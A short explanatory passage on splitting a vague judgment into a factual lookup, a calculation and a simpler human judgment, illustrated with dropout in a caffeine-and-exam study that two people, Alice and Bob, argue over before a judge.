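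Miranda suggests that knowing what we actually want may be the one part of the work that people can't hand over. That part would be hard, but people don't have to do it all at once, because Alice and Bob can often break a vague judgment into a lookup, a calculation and an easier judgment.

Alice says that the fourth caffeine study has a serious flaw because 30 of the 90 students who were given caffeine dropped out before the exam. Anyone can look up that number in the study. The 60 who stayed scored 3 points below the students without caffeine, none of whom dropped out. A program can calculate that the 30 missing students would have had to average 12 points above the students without caffeine for the whole caffeine group to score 2 points above them, as in two of the other studies.

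The judge now has to decide whether the students who left would have done that well. This is still a judgment about people, but a teacher could make it without knowing any statistics. The question of whether exam scores measure learning is harder to break down this way, because no missing number would settle it.
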